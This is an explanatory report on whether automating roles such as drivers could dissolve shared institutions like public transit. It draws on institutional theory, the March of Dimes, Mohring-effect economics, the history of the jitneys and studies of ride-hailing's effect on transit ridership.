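# When automating a role also dissolves the institution built around it

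## What it means for an institution to dissolve when a role is automated

Some institutions exist because a task takes too much money or effort for each person to handle alone. In public transit, for example, a bus driver's wage divided among forty passengers adds little to each fare, while a taxi passenger pays for all of the driver's time. Driverless taxis have no driver to pay, which removes one of the reasons for sharing a vehicle. If enough passengers then switch to private rides, a bus service can shrink until it closes. The city would lose more than a way of getting to work, since buses also carry people who cannot drive and cannot afford a taxi. The same worry applies to newspapers, professional training and parts of government, wherever a machine can cheaply do work for which people used to pool their money or effort.

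Automating the driver removes one reason for passengers to share a vehicle, but how much this matters depends on what else they share. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver costs $30 an hour, a car $10 and a bus $60. Riding alone in a taxi then costs $40 an hour, and a place on a bus with twenty passengers costs $4.50. Without drivers, the costs fall to $10 and $3. The bus is still cheaper, but the saving has dropped from $35.50 to $7, and plenty of people might pay the extra $7 to travel from door to door. These figures leave out road space. Twenty cars take up far more of the street than one bus, with or without drivers, but passengers rarely pay according to the space they use.

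### Institutions and their side functions

A role is a task or post that a person fills, such as driver, junior lawyer or soldier. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and expectations that organises a shared activity, and an organisation is one body that carries out the activity. The law professors Hartzog and Silbey make a similar distinction in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, treating medicine, education and law as institutions and hospitals, schools and courts as organisations. The distinction is useful even if they are wrong that AI systems, used as designed, degrade civic institutions. A bus company can go bankrupt while public transit continues under another operator, or it can outlive public transit by becoming a property business.

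The shared cost is the scarce or expensive thing that people pool by using an institution. For a bus, it includes the driver's wage, the vehicle and the road space.

A side function is something useful that an institution does and that its users do not pay for directly. Merton (1957) described a closely related idea from sociology in *Manifest and Latent Functions*. He called the consequences of a practice that help a group manifest functions if its members intend them, and latent functions if nobody intends or recognises them. His best-known example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremony does not produce rain, but it brings the group's scattered members together for a common activity, which Merton thought could strengthen their sense of being a group. He also quoted an earlier study, closer to the subject of this report, in which the sociologists William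 Thomas and Florian Znaniecki described Polish peasants setting up savings banks, farming circles and theatres. Each had a definite purpose, but each was also a group of people who met regularly and dealt with one another well beyond banking or farming, and these new bodies linked the village to national life.

"Side function" is a broader term than "latent function" because it also includes benefits people know about. Transit planners know that buses carry people who cannot drive, and many cities intend this. It is still a side function because commuters pay fares only for their own trips to work. When commuters stop riding, the bus system loses their fares, even if everyone understands the benefit to others. Latent functions are even more vulnerable, since people do not budget for benefits they have not noticed.

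### Dissolution and its neighbours

An institution dissolves when it ends because too few people use, staff or fund it. Several less severe changes are easy to confuse with dissolution. A transit agency that replaces its drivers with software and runs the same routes has cut jobs, but public transit continues. An agency that runs a bus every forty minutes instead of every ten offers a worse service, and it may eventually close or may continue that way for decades. A captured institution keeps its staff and budget but works mainly for a narrow group, such as its contractors. An institution that loses its purpose can also survive by taking up another, which political scientists call conversion.

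Conversion is one of five types of gradual change that Streeck and Thelen set out in the introduction to their 2005 collection *Beyond Continuity*. They thought scholars of rich democracies understated how much institutions were changing, or dismissed the changes as minor adjustments. The sociologist Dolata summarised all five types in *Radical Change as Gradual Transformation* (2011) and applied them to change that starts with a new technology. The bus system examples in the table are hypothetical.

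| Type | What happens | What it could look like for buses |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New arrangements compete with the old ones and gradually replace them | Passengers defect to a ride network that grows up beside the buses |
| Layering | People add new rules to old ones until the whole works differently | A city adds subsidised taxi rides to its timetable, and the taxis slowly take over |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while circumstances change around them | Routes stay put while homes and jobs move elsewhere |
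| Conversion | People turn an existing institution to new ends | The transit agency stops running buses and manages road charges |
| Exhaustion | The purpose becomes obsolete and the institution collapses | Nobody needs a shared ride any more, and the service closes |

Exhaustion is the closest match to dissolution by automation, but it is also the type theorists were least sure about. When Mahoney and Thelen revised the scheme in 2010, they kept the other four types and dropped exhaustion without explanation, as Dolata points out. Scholars also disagree on what the term covers. Dolata uses it for institutions that have become superfluous. *Liberalization by Exhaustion*, an article on the German welfare state and vocational training, uses it for institutions that undermine themselves by overextending their resources, which can happen while people still badly need them. A failing bus system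 could go through both if some passengers stopped needing it and the money to serve the rest then ran out. Displacement would also be involved, since the passengers who left would be switching to something else.

Thelen suspected that outright breakdown was rare, and Dolata's two case studies support this. Genetic engineering produced its first marketed drug, human insulin, in 1982. By 2006 engineered drugs still made up only about 10 percent of the $643 billion in world pharmaceutical sales, and the old chemical companies still dominated the industry. In music, physical recordings accounted for 59 percent of American sales and 91 percent of German sales in 2009, a decade into file sharing. Dolata concluded that sectors facing a new technology typically spend one or two decades adjusting, through several types of change at once, and that the established players mostly survive. The cases are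 decent evidence about speed but weaker evidence about survival, partly because the music figures stop in the middle of the change, and partly because drug companies and record labels could sell the new product themselves. Neither business depended on customers sharing a cost that the technology then removed. Still, if transit systems change at a similar pace, one that is dissolving will look for years like one that is only getting worse.

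### The March of Dimes

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity, is a difficult case for the view that an institution ends with its purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in 1938 to fight polio, a disease that crippled thousands of people, mostly children, in summer outbreaks. An ordinary family would have struggled to pay for the long care of a paralysed child and could not have paid for virus research. The foundation shared these costs among tens of millions of Americans, who gave small sums through a fundraising campaign called the March of Dimes. By the 1950s it had 3,100 local chapters, and according to the March of Dimes' own history, volunteers ran them almost entirely.

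In 1951 Jonas Salk, working on one of the foundation's grants, began to develop a polio vaccine. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) uses the charity's archives to reconstruct what followed. Over lunch that year, its president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors and told Melvin Glasser that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He recruited Glasser to plan for the future full time. Glasser had Gallup survey 2,000 people about the foundation, while researchers at Columbia University interviewed 234 chapter leaders and another 1,000 members of the public. He wrote 28 criteria for a new mission and found 16 urgent health problems. The foundation's leaders turned down geriatrics, partly because O'Connor thought it would not interest the chapters. They also rejected mental illness because they could not see what useful work volunteers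 would do. They settled on arthritis and birth defects, which, like polio, could cripple children.

The vaccine succeeded in April 1955, and O'Connor announced the new programme in July 1958. The foundation had planned for several years but still went into crisis. Donations peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, fell for ten years, and did not return to that figure until the 1980s, even without adjusting for inflation. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for that care, but he stopped in 1960. Headquarters merged chapters to save money, and more volunteers quit than anyone had expected. Donations rose again only in 1965, after the foundation had given up arthritis and concentrated on birth defects. By 2008 it had 52 chapters, more than 3 million volunteers and revenues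 above $244 million. The charity's own history leaves out arthritis and describes the 1958 press conference as the announcement of a birth defects mission.

So losing its purpose is not enough to end an institution, or at least an organisation. Hartzog and Silbey fairly cite the March of Dimes as an example of how such bodies adapt, though its lost decade of income suggests that adapting was difficult. The charity had the unusual advantages of four years' warning, a famous name, and a network of donors and researchers who could be as useful against one disease as against another. It also had O'Connor, an autocratic leader by Baghdady and Maddock's account. Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where the rules leave room for interpretation and opponents have little power to block a change, and O'Connor had considerable freedom on both counts. The rival Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation did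 not. Its national officials agreed to merge with O'Connor's foundation, but its chapters voted the merger down. Bus depots and timetables are probably harder to turn to a new use than a list of donors.

An institution can survive while losing some of its functions. The charity that gave polio patients financial help still exists today, but patients lost that help in 1960. The argument about automation therefore has to address separately whether an institution survives and whether its functions do.

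### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The institution exists to share a cost.
2. Automation removes that cost.
3. Enough people then leave that the institution fails.
4. The institution also performed side functions.
5. Nothing else takes those functions over.

The conclusion is that people lose something valuable that nobody chose to give up. Premises 1 to 3, if true, establish only that the institution dissolves, which can happen without harm if it did one job and a machine now does that job better. Premises 4 and 5 are needed to show that the closure is a loss.

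Read strictly, premise 1 is false of almost every institution, because institutions last for many reasons. The argument still works if enough people use the institution for the saving that it could not survive without them. Premise 2 is often only partly true. The bus figures show that automation removes the driver's wage but not the need for a vehicle and road space. Automation may also make the institution itself cheaper to run, since buses can be driverless too.

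The March of Dimes survived because premise 3 did not hold for it. Many of its donors left and it shrank, but it recovered. How many departures an institution can survive depends on how much of its cost stays fixed when users leave and on who pays. A tax-funded service can lose most of its users and keep running if voters allow it.

Premise 4 looks safe because an institution nearly always has some side function, but Merton's work gives a reason for caution. Elwell's *Merton on Structural Functionalism* explains that Merton rejected the assumption that every widespread practice benefits society as a whole. A practice can help some groups and not others, and it can also have harmful consequences, which he called dysfunctions. A list of what an institution did on the side therefore has to include the harm it caused.

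Premise 5 is easier to assume than to establish. Merton called it a "major theorem" that the same function can be "diversely fulfilled by alternative items". For example, a driverless taxi paid for with a public voucher could carry a blind passenger as well as a bus does, perhaps better. O'Connor in effect relied on premise 5 when he argued that closing his foundation would be "a criminal disservice to the American people", given its experience and its ties to communities. He may have been right, but he was the foundation's president, and people who run institutions can be expected to think them irreplaceable. Establishing the premise requires checking, in each case, what else could do the work and who would pay for it.

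When many individual decisions together dissolve an institution, the people making them haven't chosen its loss. A passenger who takes a driverless taxi on a wet morning is only choosing a dry ride. But once the danger is public knowledge, it becomes less true that nobody chose the loss. A city council that sees its bus service dissolving and does nothing has made a kind of choice.

### Two directions of departure

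The argument so far has been about people who leave an institution because they no longer need it. An institution may also stop needing people. An army with enough autonomous weapons has little use for recruits, and a law firm whose software drafts the contracts can stop hiring junior lawyers. These people haven't found something better elsewhere, and many would stay if they could.

When users leave an institution, it runs short of money or members, and its weakness is obvious. An institution that sheds its people may instead grow richer and more capable, so by most ordinary measures it is flourishing, but it no longer depends on them. That dependence can itself be a side function, because people who are needed can bargain, refuse or strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) bases its thesis on this point, arguing that economies and states serve human interests partly because they rely on human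 labour and thought.

The remedy depends on whether people are leaving an institution or the institution no longer needs them. A subsidy may keep a bus route open after half its passengers have gone, but it doesn't obviously help people whom an institution no longer needs, because that institution isn't short of money. Public transit could face both problems at once, with passengers moving to driverless taxis while the agency replaces its own drivers. Losing passengers would threaten the service, while replacing drivers would keep it running, possibly at lower cost, but leave them unable to stop it by going on strike.

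## How losing some users can end a shared service

A bus that loses a third of its passengers costs nearly as much to run as before. The operator pays the same driver for the same hours but collects less in fares. It can find the money elsewhere or run fewer buses. If it runs fewer buses, the remaining passengers wait longer, and some of them leave too. Premise 3 of the argument, that enough people leave for the institution to fail, rests largely on these later departures. A cheap taxi may attract only a minority of passengers at first, but the worse timetable can then cause people who never much wanted a taxi to leave.

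### The Mohring effect

Transport economists call the reverse of this process the Mohring effect. Silva (2022) defines it as the fall in everyone's waiting time when demand for public transport rises and the operator responds with more frequent service. *Optimization and Scale Economies in Urban Bus Transportation* (Mohring, 1971) gives a simple example. A bus runs every 20 minutes, demand doubles, and the company doubles the number of buses. The company's cost per passenger and the time each passenger spends on board stay the same. But a bus now comes every 10 minutes, so people who turn up at random wait 5 minutes on average instead of 10.

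Twice as many passengers justify fewer than twice as many buses. Suppose N passengers an hour value their waiting time at w dollars an hour, and each bus costs c dollars an hour to run. With f buses an hour, the average wait is 1/(2f) hours, so the buses and the waiting together cost cf + Nw/(2f). That total is lowest when f = √(Nw/2c). Frequency should rise with the square root of ridership, so twice the passengers justify about 1.4 times the buses. Mohring credited this rule to the economist William Vickrey. Mohring's own fuller model also allowed for bus speeds, since each bus makes fewer stops when more buses share the same passengers. In that model, frequency rose somewhat faster than the square root of ridership.

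Under this rule, a bus operator that loses half its passengers should cut frequency by only 29 percent, which raises the cost of running buses for each remaining passenger by 41 percent. The operator then needs more money per passenger just when its income is falling. *Beyond the Mohring effect* explains that a system with more riders can also support more lines, which shortens the walk to the stop. A system that keeps losing riders eventually closes lines, so its passengers have to walk further as well as wait longer.

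Mohring opened his paper with the downward spiral, in which fewer riders lead to less frequent service, which leads to fewer riders. He saw it as an ordinary case of increasing returns to scale and thought a subsidy was the right response. Because each extra passenger helps the others, a fare high enough to cover the operator's costs keeps too many people off the bus. Using figures from Minneapolis and St Paul, he calculated that the best policy would cut the 30-cent fare by about 40 percent at peak times and 75 percent at other times, and expand the fleet from 600 buses to about 850. If no new passengers came, fares would cover only about 40 percent of costs.

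These results depend on some rough inputs, including his assumption that people mind an hour of waiting three times as much as an hour of riding. He also thought people would keep giving up bus travel as they grew richer, and that the subsidy would probably only slow the decline. On this view, the spiral steepens a decline that something else has started.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers give an idea of how much steeper. Suppose a bus line has M potential riders an hour, meaning people who would use it if they never had to wait, and it loses 10 of them for each minute of average wait. With f buses an hour the average wait is 30/f minutes, so the number who actually ride is N = M − 300/f. Each rider brings in $5, made up of a $2 fare and a $3 public subsidy, and each bus-hour costs $150. The agency spends what it takes in, so f = 5N/150 = N/30. Substituting this for f gives N =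 M − 9,000/N, or

N² − MN + 9,000 = 0.

With M = 240, the line settles at about 193 riders an hour. (The equation has another solution, at about 47 riders, but it is unstable. If a long strike pushed ridership below 47, the line would go on shrinking until it closed.)

Suppose a cheap taxi service takes 15 percent of the potential riders, so that M falls to 204. If the timetable stayed the same, the bus would lose 36 riders and keep 157. But 157 riders don't bring in enough to pay for that timetable, so the agency cuts service and ridership drops to 147. Further cuts reduce ridership to 143 and then 141, and it settles at about 139. The line has lost 28 percent of its riders, nearly twice the share of potential riders that the taxis took.

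Below M = 190 the equation has no solution, so no level of service can cover its costs. A 21 percent fall in potential riders is enough to close the line. Just above that threshold the line still carries about 95 people an hour, so a small further loss of demand ends a usable service.

The closure can take a very long time, however. If the agency revises its timetable once a year and M drops from 240 to 170, the line closes in about five years, but if M drops only to 189, the line lasts for more than 30. For about 20 of those years it loses roughly one rider a year, so ridership appears to have stabilized. Then it falls from 79 to zero in the last five years. Steady ridership after a shock is therefore weak evidence that a service is safe.

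Two changes, each made separately, would save the line at M = 189.

| Potential riders an hour | Income and costs | Actual riders | Buses an hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | $5 per rider, $150 per bus-hour | 193 | 6.4 | 4.7 minutes |
| 204 | Same | 139 | 4.6 | 6.5 minutes |
| 189 | Same | 0 | 0 | No service |
| 189 | $2 fare plus a fixed grant of $581 an hour, $150 per bus-hour | 136 | 5.7 | 5.3 minutes |
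| 189 | $5 per rider, $90 per bus-hour (driverless) | 154 | 8.6 | 3.5 minutes |

The $581 grant costs taxpayers about as much as the $3-per-rider subsidy did when 193 people rode, although it works out to about $4.27 for each remaining rider. The line survives because its funding no longer shrinks each time a rider leaves.

The driverless bus does even better under the original funding rule, keeping the line open until M falls below about 147. A 40 percent saving is a reasonable assumption if the vehicle and its supervision are cheap enough, since Mohring put drivers at about 70 percent of the cost of running buses. The same automation that makes taxis cheap could therefore also keep the bus running. Whether the line closes depends on its funding rule and costs as well as on how many people the taxis attract.

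The model is crude. On real bus lines, some passengers have no other way to travel and will put up with almost any wait, and councils don't usually set timetables by formula. The model also assumes every rider is worth the same to the agency, which is rarely true.

### Which passengers leave first

An operator that charges everyone the same fare makes money on some passengers and loses it on others. Cross-subsidy means using the surplus from profitable services to keep unprofitable ones going. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 passengers make short trips that cost the operator $1 each, 100 make long trips that cost it $3 each, and everyone pays $2. The operator breaks even. If 30 short-trip passengers leave, it loses $60 in fares and saves at most $30, so it runs at a loss. If 30 long-trip passengers leave instead, it loses the same $60 but can save up to $90, which would leave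 it better off.

A competitor has good reason to target the short trips, because it can charge $1.50 for them and still make money without having to serve the suburbs. If the operator then raises the flat fare to make up the lost revenue, more short-trip passengers leave. If it starts charging by distance, it keeps them but raises the price for people at the end of the line. Either way, the competitor has removed the surplus that paid for the long trips.

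Passengers on a packed rush-hour bus can be less profitable than they appear, because the operator has to keep extra vehicles and drivers for a few hours of heavy use. Mohring estimated that an additional bus-hour cost $12.75 at peak times and $5.60 at other times.

### Exit and voice

Passengers also differ in how much trouble they can make for a failing service. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory around this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), starting from a puzzle about the Nigerian railways. The railways were losing business to trucks even on long hauls that suited trains, such as carrying peanuts from the north of the country to the ports. Hirschman thought this competition had made reform less likely, although economists would normally expect it to force the railways to improve.

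When a service gets worse, customers can leave, which Albert Hirschman called exit, or complain or organise to get it repaired, which he called voice. In Nigeria, exit had little effect on the railway's managers because they could count on the government to cover their losses. Voice was weak because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch to trucks. Without trucks, they would have had to stay with the railway and push for better service.

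When the people who care most about a service's quality also have the best alternatives, the service loses its best critics as they leave. For example, a bus passenger who knows how to get a councillor's attention may also be able to afford taxis. Their exit does less damage if they keep a stake in the service, like an employer whose staff still arrive by bus. Hirschman didn't think exit was always harmful. If a few alert customers leave promptly while others stay, the managers get a warning and still have enough income to act on it. Loyalty helps by delaying exit long enough for complaints to work.

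This complicates the case for a fixed grant. In the worked example, the grant saves the bus line because the agency's income depends less on ridership, but that also gives its managers less reason to worry when passengers leave. The example assumes that they still spend the money on frequent buses. Nigeria's railways give some reason to doubt this. According to *Privatisation of the Nigerian Railway Corporation*, successive governments spent several billion dollars on the railways, which still had problems with operations, management and patronage. That record is consistent with Hirschman's theory, though a state railway can fail for many other reasons.

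### The jitneys

The closest historical test of premise 3 in urban transport began in Los Angeles in the summer of 1914, when car owners started picking up passengers along the streetcar routes for five cents. The cars were called jitneys, after a slang word for a nickel. Car dealers had surplus used cars, and a recession had left many men looking for work. *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars* (Slater, 1997) gives a peak of 62,000 licensed jitneys in the United States in 1915. The number is uncertain, since one trade magazine estimated 24,000 for 1916 by doubling its subscriber count. The driver was still a cost, but a low one. *Competition's Moment* (Davis, 1989), a history of the Canadian jitneys, estimates that an owner could clear no more than $2 to $2.50 a day.

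Jitneys were faster than streetcars and came more often. Saltzman and Solomon, in *Jitney Operations in the United States*, report that they drew off as many as half the peak-hour streetcar passengers along their routes in places such as Paterson, Bridgeport and Detroit. The Saturday Evening Post's *Will Uber Share the Jitney’s Fate?* (2015) includes a contemporary estimate that one city's jitneys took in more than $1 million a year, about 75 percent of it income that the streetcar company had lost. The company complained that it could not cut its costs to match, because it had to pay for rails, cables and streetcars, while a jitney owner had to pay only for a car.

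Winnipeg's streetcar company blamed jitneys for over $1 million in lost fares between 1915 and April 1918, according to Taxi Library's *Winnipeg Cab History*. The company ran its first deficit in 1917, its $100 shares fell to $36, and by February 1918 it could not meet its financial obligations. Streetcar companies were lobbying for protection at the time, so they had an incentive to blame jitneys for as much as possible.

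The companies also accused jitneys of taking the short-distance, rush-hour passengers whose nickels paid for the suburban lines. Davis disputes this. Vancouver's streetcar system needed 70 percent more cars at peak hours in December 1913 than it did for its basic service, so he argues that a rival willing to carry some of the rush-hour crowd could have helped it. He is right that the peak was costly, but jitneys may not have relieved much of it. Saltzman and Solomon say the jitneys took an even larger share of passengers outside the peak. They also describe a 1957 survey of St. Louis, where shared "service cars" still ran on three routes and carried about 70 percent of public transport passengers on them at midday and about 50 percent in the rush hours. If this was typical, the streetcars were losing people who would have filled empty seats and keeping the crowds that required extra vehicles.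 The evidence comes from only a few cities, so it does not settle the dispute.

In most places, local governments stopped the spiral before it was complete. Slater puts the number of American jitneys at 39,000 in January 1916 and 6,000 by the end of that year. Some cities made jitneys stop at every intersection or keep below 10 miles an hour. In *The Jitneys*, Eckert and Hilton (1972) thought the most effective rule was the one requiring each owner to post a bond against accident claims. Davis found that in Canada the bond typically cost $200 to $250 a year, or about a hundred days' earnings, and that Canadian insurers refused to issue one at any price.

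Davis thinks money was the decisive reason for these rules. Cities taxed the streetcar companies heavily and could not easily collect the same amount from thousands of car owners. Many companies also had to pave the streets around their tracks, so streetcar passengers helped pay for the roads the jitneys used. Suburban property owners feared losing both the streetcar and the flat fare, and the streetcar workers' union feared for its members' jobs. All these people had a stake in the streetcars whether or not they rode them, and unlike the Nigerian railway's best customers, they stayed to fight for the service.

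Influential passengers could also protect jitneys. In St. Louis, the jitneys, called service cars, carried mainly white, middle-class passengers in the 1930s and survived repeated takeover attempts by the transit companies. By the late 1950s most of their passengers were black, and in 1965 the public transit operator bought them out and ended the service. Saltzman and Solomon believe the change in passengers was a large part of the reason, though they also mention the incoming mayor's business interests.

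### What happened to the streetcars

The streetcar companies still struggled after the jitneys were gone. The Federal Electric Railways Commission (1920), which President Wilson appointed to investigate the industry, found 62 companies in receivership in May 1919, and another 56 entered it over the next 13 months. Dozens had torn up or abandoned track. The commission accepted that jitneys had taken "the most profitable part" of the traffic in some places. But people nationwide were riding streetcars more than before, so a general loss of passengers cannot explain the crisis.

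Jitneys and private cars were one of about fifteen causes on the commission's list. Promoters had issued stock without real investment behind it and built lines into unprofitable territory to sell land. Above all, contracts with cities often fixed the fare at five cents, while wartime inflation raised the cost of labour by 85 to 90 percent and of some materials by far more. By July 1920 regulators had allowed higher fares in more than 500 cities, and the commission reported a slight improvement. Rising costs and a fixed fare can close a shared service that many people still want. With M still at 240 and no competitor, the invented bus line closes if the cost of a bus-hour rises by more than 60 percent while its income per rider stays at $5.

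Streetcar ridership peaked at 13.8 billion trips in 1920 and fell to 11.8 billion by 1929. Slater argues that buses took the riders first, because combined bus and streetcar ridership kept growing until 1926. Private cars mattered more after that, as the number in use nearly tripled over the decade. Streetcars in small towns were the most vulnerable, since companies still had to pay for the rails and wires of a half-empty line. By 1937, half of the American cities with public transport had only buses, and 4 percent had only streetcars. In many cases, the streetcar companies themselves had switched to buses. Saltzman and Solomon report that electric railway companies had 370 buses in 1922 and 8,277 in 1927.

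So the streetcar largely disappeared, while public transit continued, at least for a time, in a cheaper vehicle. The episode supports the claim that losing some passengers can ruin a company with high fixed costs, but it gives much less support to the claim that such a loss ends the institution. It is also an imperfect precedent for driverless taxis, because jitney passengers still shared a vehicle with strangers and the cities intervened within about two years.

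Some historians think suppressing the jitneys was a mistake. Eckert and Hilton blamed it for much of what people later disliked about urban transport, and Davis argues that in Canada it deprived public transit of its only fast and flexible alternative to the private car. Neither can show what would have happened otherwise, but New Jersey, which let buses compete with streetcars, provides some evidence. By 1922 it had 27 percent of the country's buses and 3 percent of its people. Slater, who argues against transit regulation throughout his article, emphasizes this, but a densely populated state would probably have had more buses than average anyway. In Atlantic City the jitneys did help put the street railway out of business, and they were still carrying passengers there more than half a century later.

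## What ride-hailing did to public transit ridership

In the early 2010s Uber and Lyft began offering car rides booked by phone, usually for less than the price of a taxi. Passengers still paid for a driver, so this was a milder change than driverless taxis would be, but it is the best modern test of premise 3. If a cheap private ride can end a shared service, transit agencies should have lost passengers after Uber arrived, and at least a few should have cut their networks or closed.

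Ride-hailing could either reduce or increase public transit ridership. It is a substitute for transit when someone takes an Uber across town instead of the bus, but a complement when someone takes an Uber to a train station that is too far to walk to. It can also serve as a backup, since a commuter who knows she can get home quickly if her child falls ill may be more willing to rely on the bus on ordinary days. Researchers have tried for years to find out which effect is larger, and some find that ridership falls while others find that it rises.

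### Comparing cities before and after Uber

Many of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose transit ridership grows by 3 percent in the year after Uber arrives in one city, and by 5 percent over the same year in a similar city without Uber. Researchers would use the second city to estimate what would have happened in the first, and conclude that Uber reduced ridership there by about 2 percent. This works only if ridership would have grown at the same rate in both cities without Uber, which economists call the parallel trends assumption.

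Hall, Palsson and Price (2018), in *Is Uber a substitute or complement for public transit?*, applied the method to monthly ridership at American transit agencies from 2004 to 2015. Uber entered 196 of the metropolitan areas in their data, at different times. Leaving out an adjustment for the seasons, their equation is

log(ridership) = βD + agency effect + month effect + city trend + controls + error.

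D is 0 until UberX, the company's standard service, starts in a city, and 1 from then on. The agency effect accounts for permanent differences between transit agencies, such as those in New York and Pocatello, Idaho. The month effect accounts for national events such as a recession, and the city trend accounts for each city's own steady growth or decline. The controls include fares, population, employment and the amount of service. After these adjustments, β is roughly the proportional change in ridership that came with Uber.

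Uber does not appear to have chosen cities where transit was already changing, a choice that would have distorted estimates of its effect on ridership. Its executives told Hall and his colleagues that they had not considered transit when deciding where to expand, and the company entered cities roughly in order of population. Ridership also showed no unusual trend in the two years before Uber arrived.

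Uber's arrival changed transit ridership by 0.3 percent on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the effect grew, and after two years ridership was about 5 percent higher than it would have been without Uber. Ridership also rose more in cities where Uber was more popular, as measured by the share of Google searches for its name.

Effects varied widely around this average, depending on the size of the city and of the transit agency. Uber's arrival reduced ridership by 5.9 percent in metropolitan areas with fewer than about 280,000 people and raised it by 0.8 percent in larger ones. It raised ridership by 6 percent at small agencies and reduced it by 2.1 percent at large ones. In large cities, small agencies gained about 7 percent, while large agencies lost about 2 percent. Hall and colleagues suggest that small agencies gained because their buses left more gaps in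 routes and timetables for Uber to fill.

The 5 percent gain is also an average across agencies, so a suburban agency with a few dozen buses counts as much as New York's. The median agency in the data had about 121,000 boardings a month, while the mean was nearly 1.6 million because a few agencies are enormous. When the researchers weighted agencies by ridership, Uber's effect was very small and statistically insignificant. Uber could therefore increase ridership at the typical agency without increasing transit ridership as a whole.

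The gain may also have depended on prices at the time. The typical minimum Uber fare was $5, while transit fares averaged about $1, and the researchers thought this gap was one reason Uber supplemented transit more than it replaced it. Much cheaper car rides could replace transit more than they supplement it.

### Estimates that show a loss

Graehler, Mucci and Erhardt (2019), in *Understanding the Recent Transit Ridership Decline in Major US Cities*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They counted the years since ride-hailing arrived in each city, not only whether it was present. For each additional year, ridership fell by 1.3 percent on heavy rail, such as subways, and by 1.7 percent on buses. METRO Magazine reported a possible bus loss of nearly 13 percent over eight years, which is the 1.7 percent annual decline compounded.

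Counting the years since ride-hailing arrived is more realistic than a simple before-and-after comparison, because the companies needed time to recruit drivers and find customers. But the count goes up by one every year in every city, whether ride-hailing is booming there or barely exists. If some other gradual change was also reducing ridership in the 2010s, this kind of model's estimate of ride-hailing's effect could easily include that loss.

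The National Academies' *Recent Decline in Public Transportation Ridership* (2022), a larger study covering 209 metropolitan areas from 2012 to 2018, accounts for more of the other changes, including service, fares, fuel prices, incomes and home working. Bus ridership fell by 1.9 percent for each year after ride-hailing arrived in the areas with the largest transit budgets, and by 3.4 percent a year elsewhere. Rail ridership fell by 2.2 percent a year in medium-sized systems but did not change significantly in the largest. *Why has public transit ridership declined in the United States?* (Erhardt, Hoque and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results from a version of the analysis with 215 areas.

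The study has its own weaknesses. It still measures ride-hailing by years since entry. The researchers tried more than 100 versions of the model and chose one partly by how well it fitted and how defensible its results were, which can make a result look firmer than it is. They also left New York out of the main analysis because it accounts for about 40 percent of the country's transit ridership and had followed a different trend.

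### San Francisco's buses and trains

San Francisco was Uber's first market, and researchers there have had better data than just the date the service began. Neither the companies nor the state regulator would release full trip records, so a team with funding from the county's transportation authority used data collected automatically from the two largest companies' systems. Six weeks of data from 2016 showed where and when drivers picked people up. The team compared these pickups with passenger counts on the city's buses in 2010 and 2015.

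Over those five years, the number of jobs in San Francisco grew by 25 percent and the city ran 11 percent more bus miles, yet bus ridership rose by only 0.3 percent. In the main model, ridership in 2015 was 8.6 percent lower than it would have been without ride-hailing, and in a second model it was 10.8 percent lower. The losses were greatest downtown, where ride-hailing was busiest. There was no significant effect on light rail ridership.

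A rough calculation gives a similar answer for the buses. The companies carried about 137,000 people a day within the city in 2015. If 30 percent of them would otherwise have used transit, as a survey suggested, and three-quarters of those boardings would have been on buses, the buses lost about 39,000 boardings a day, or 8 percent of the total, after allowing for transfers. The main difficulty is that jobs and ride-hailing grew fastest in the same districts, so the models may not have separated their effects properly. If the models understated how many passengers the new jobs should have brought, the true loss was larger.

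*Does Uber reduce public transit ridership?* (Grant and Sturgeon, 2024) uses ten years of hourly passenger counts from Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), covering 1,892 pairs of stations. It examines how passengers responded to weather and traffic, which ride-hailing companies don't control. Uncomfortable temperatures had always kept some passengers away, and they kept more away after ride-hailing arrived. Fewer people than before took the train when highway traffic was moving freely, but more did when it slowed to below about 50 miles an hour. About 1 in 100 morning train commuters also began travelling home some other way, presumably by Uber.

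Commuters mostly kept riding BART, but ridership at night and to the airport fell sharply. The St. Louis service cars had similarly taken a larger share of passengers at midday than in the rush hour. BART still needed enough trains for its commuters, but it had fewer passengers at other times. It was also losing some of its more expensive trips, such as the one from downtown San Francisco to the airport, which cost $8.95 in 2017, compared with about $30 by UberX.

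Grant and Sturgeon's estimate of the overall loss is harder to accept. They calculate that ride-hailing reduced ridership by about 10 percent "year over year", or roughly 31,000 daily trips for each year it was available. Over four years, that would mean more than 120,000 lost trips a day. Yet by the end of 2018 BART's ridership was only 60,000 to 85,000 below the trend it had followed before ride-hailing. Their estimate could be right only if the region's growth would otherwise have pushed ridership far above that trend, and they have no second city for comparison to show whether it would have. Their figure for lost fares, which reaches $200 million in 2018, may be too high for the same reason.

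### What passengers would have done instead

Regina Clewlow and Gouri Shankar Mishra of the University of California, Davis, took a more direct approach and surveyed 4,094 adults in major American cities. They sampled the general population, whereas earlier surveys had relied on people who used a particular service and chose to respond, according to Streetsblog's *Uber and Lyft Are Cannibalizing Transit in Major American Cities* (2017). Ride-hailing users reported taking the bus less and commuter rail more.

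Surveys avoid the problem of finding a comparable city, but people may not know what they would have done. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026) gives the example of a woman who sells her car because she can now call an Uber in an emergency. On the day she calls one, she would truthfully tell a survey that she would otherwise have taken the bus. But if Uber had never existed, she would still own the car and would rarely take the bus. Her answer counts as a loss for transit, although transit gained a regular passenger when she sold her car.

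Other figures sometimes cited in this debate are even less informative. In a 2016 Pew survey, 56 percent of people who used Uber every week also used transit every week, compared with 9 percent of people who never used Uber. This could mean that the services support each other, or just that both are popular in city centres. Streetsblog's *Study* (2019) reports that daily Uber and Lyft trips in New York grew from 60,000 to 600,000 between 2015 and 2018, while daily transit boardings fell by 580,000. The two changes are almost equal, but only a third of ride-hailing passengers in a San Francisco survey named transit as their next best option. If New Yorkers were at all similar, something else must have contributed to the fall.

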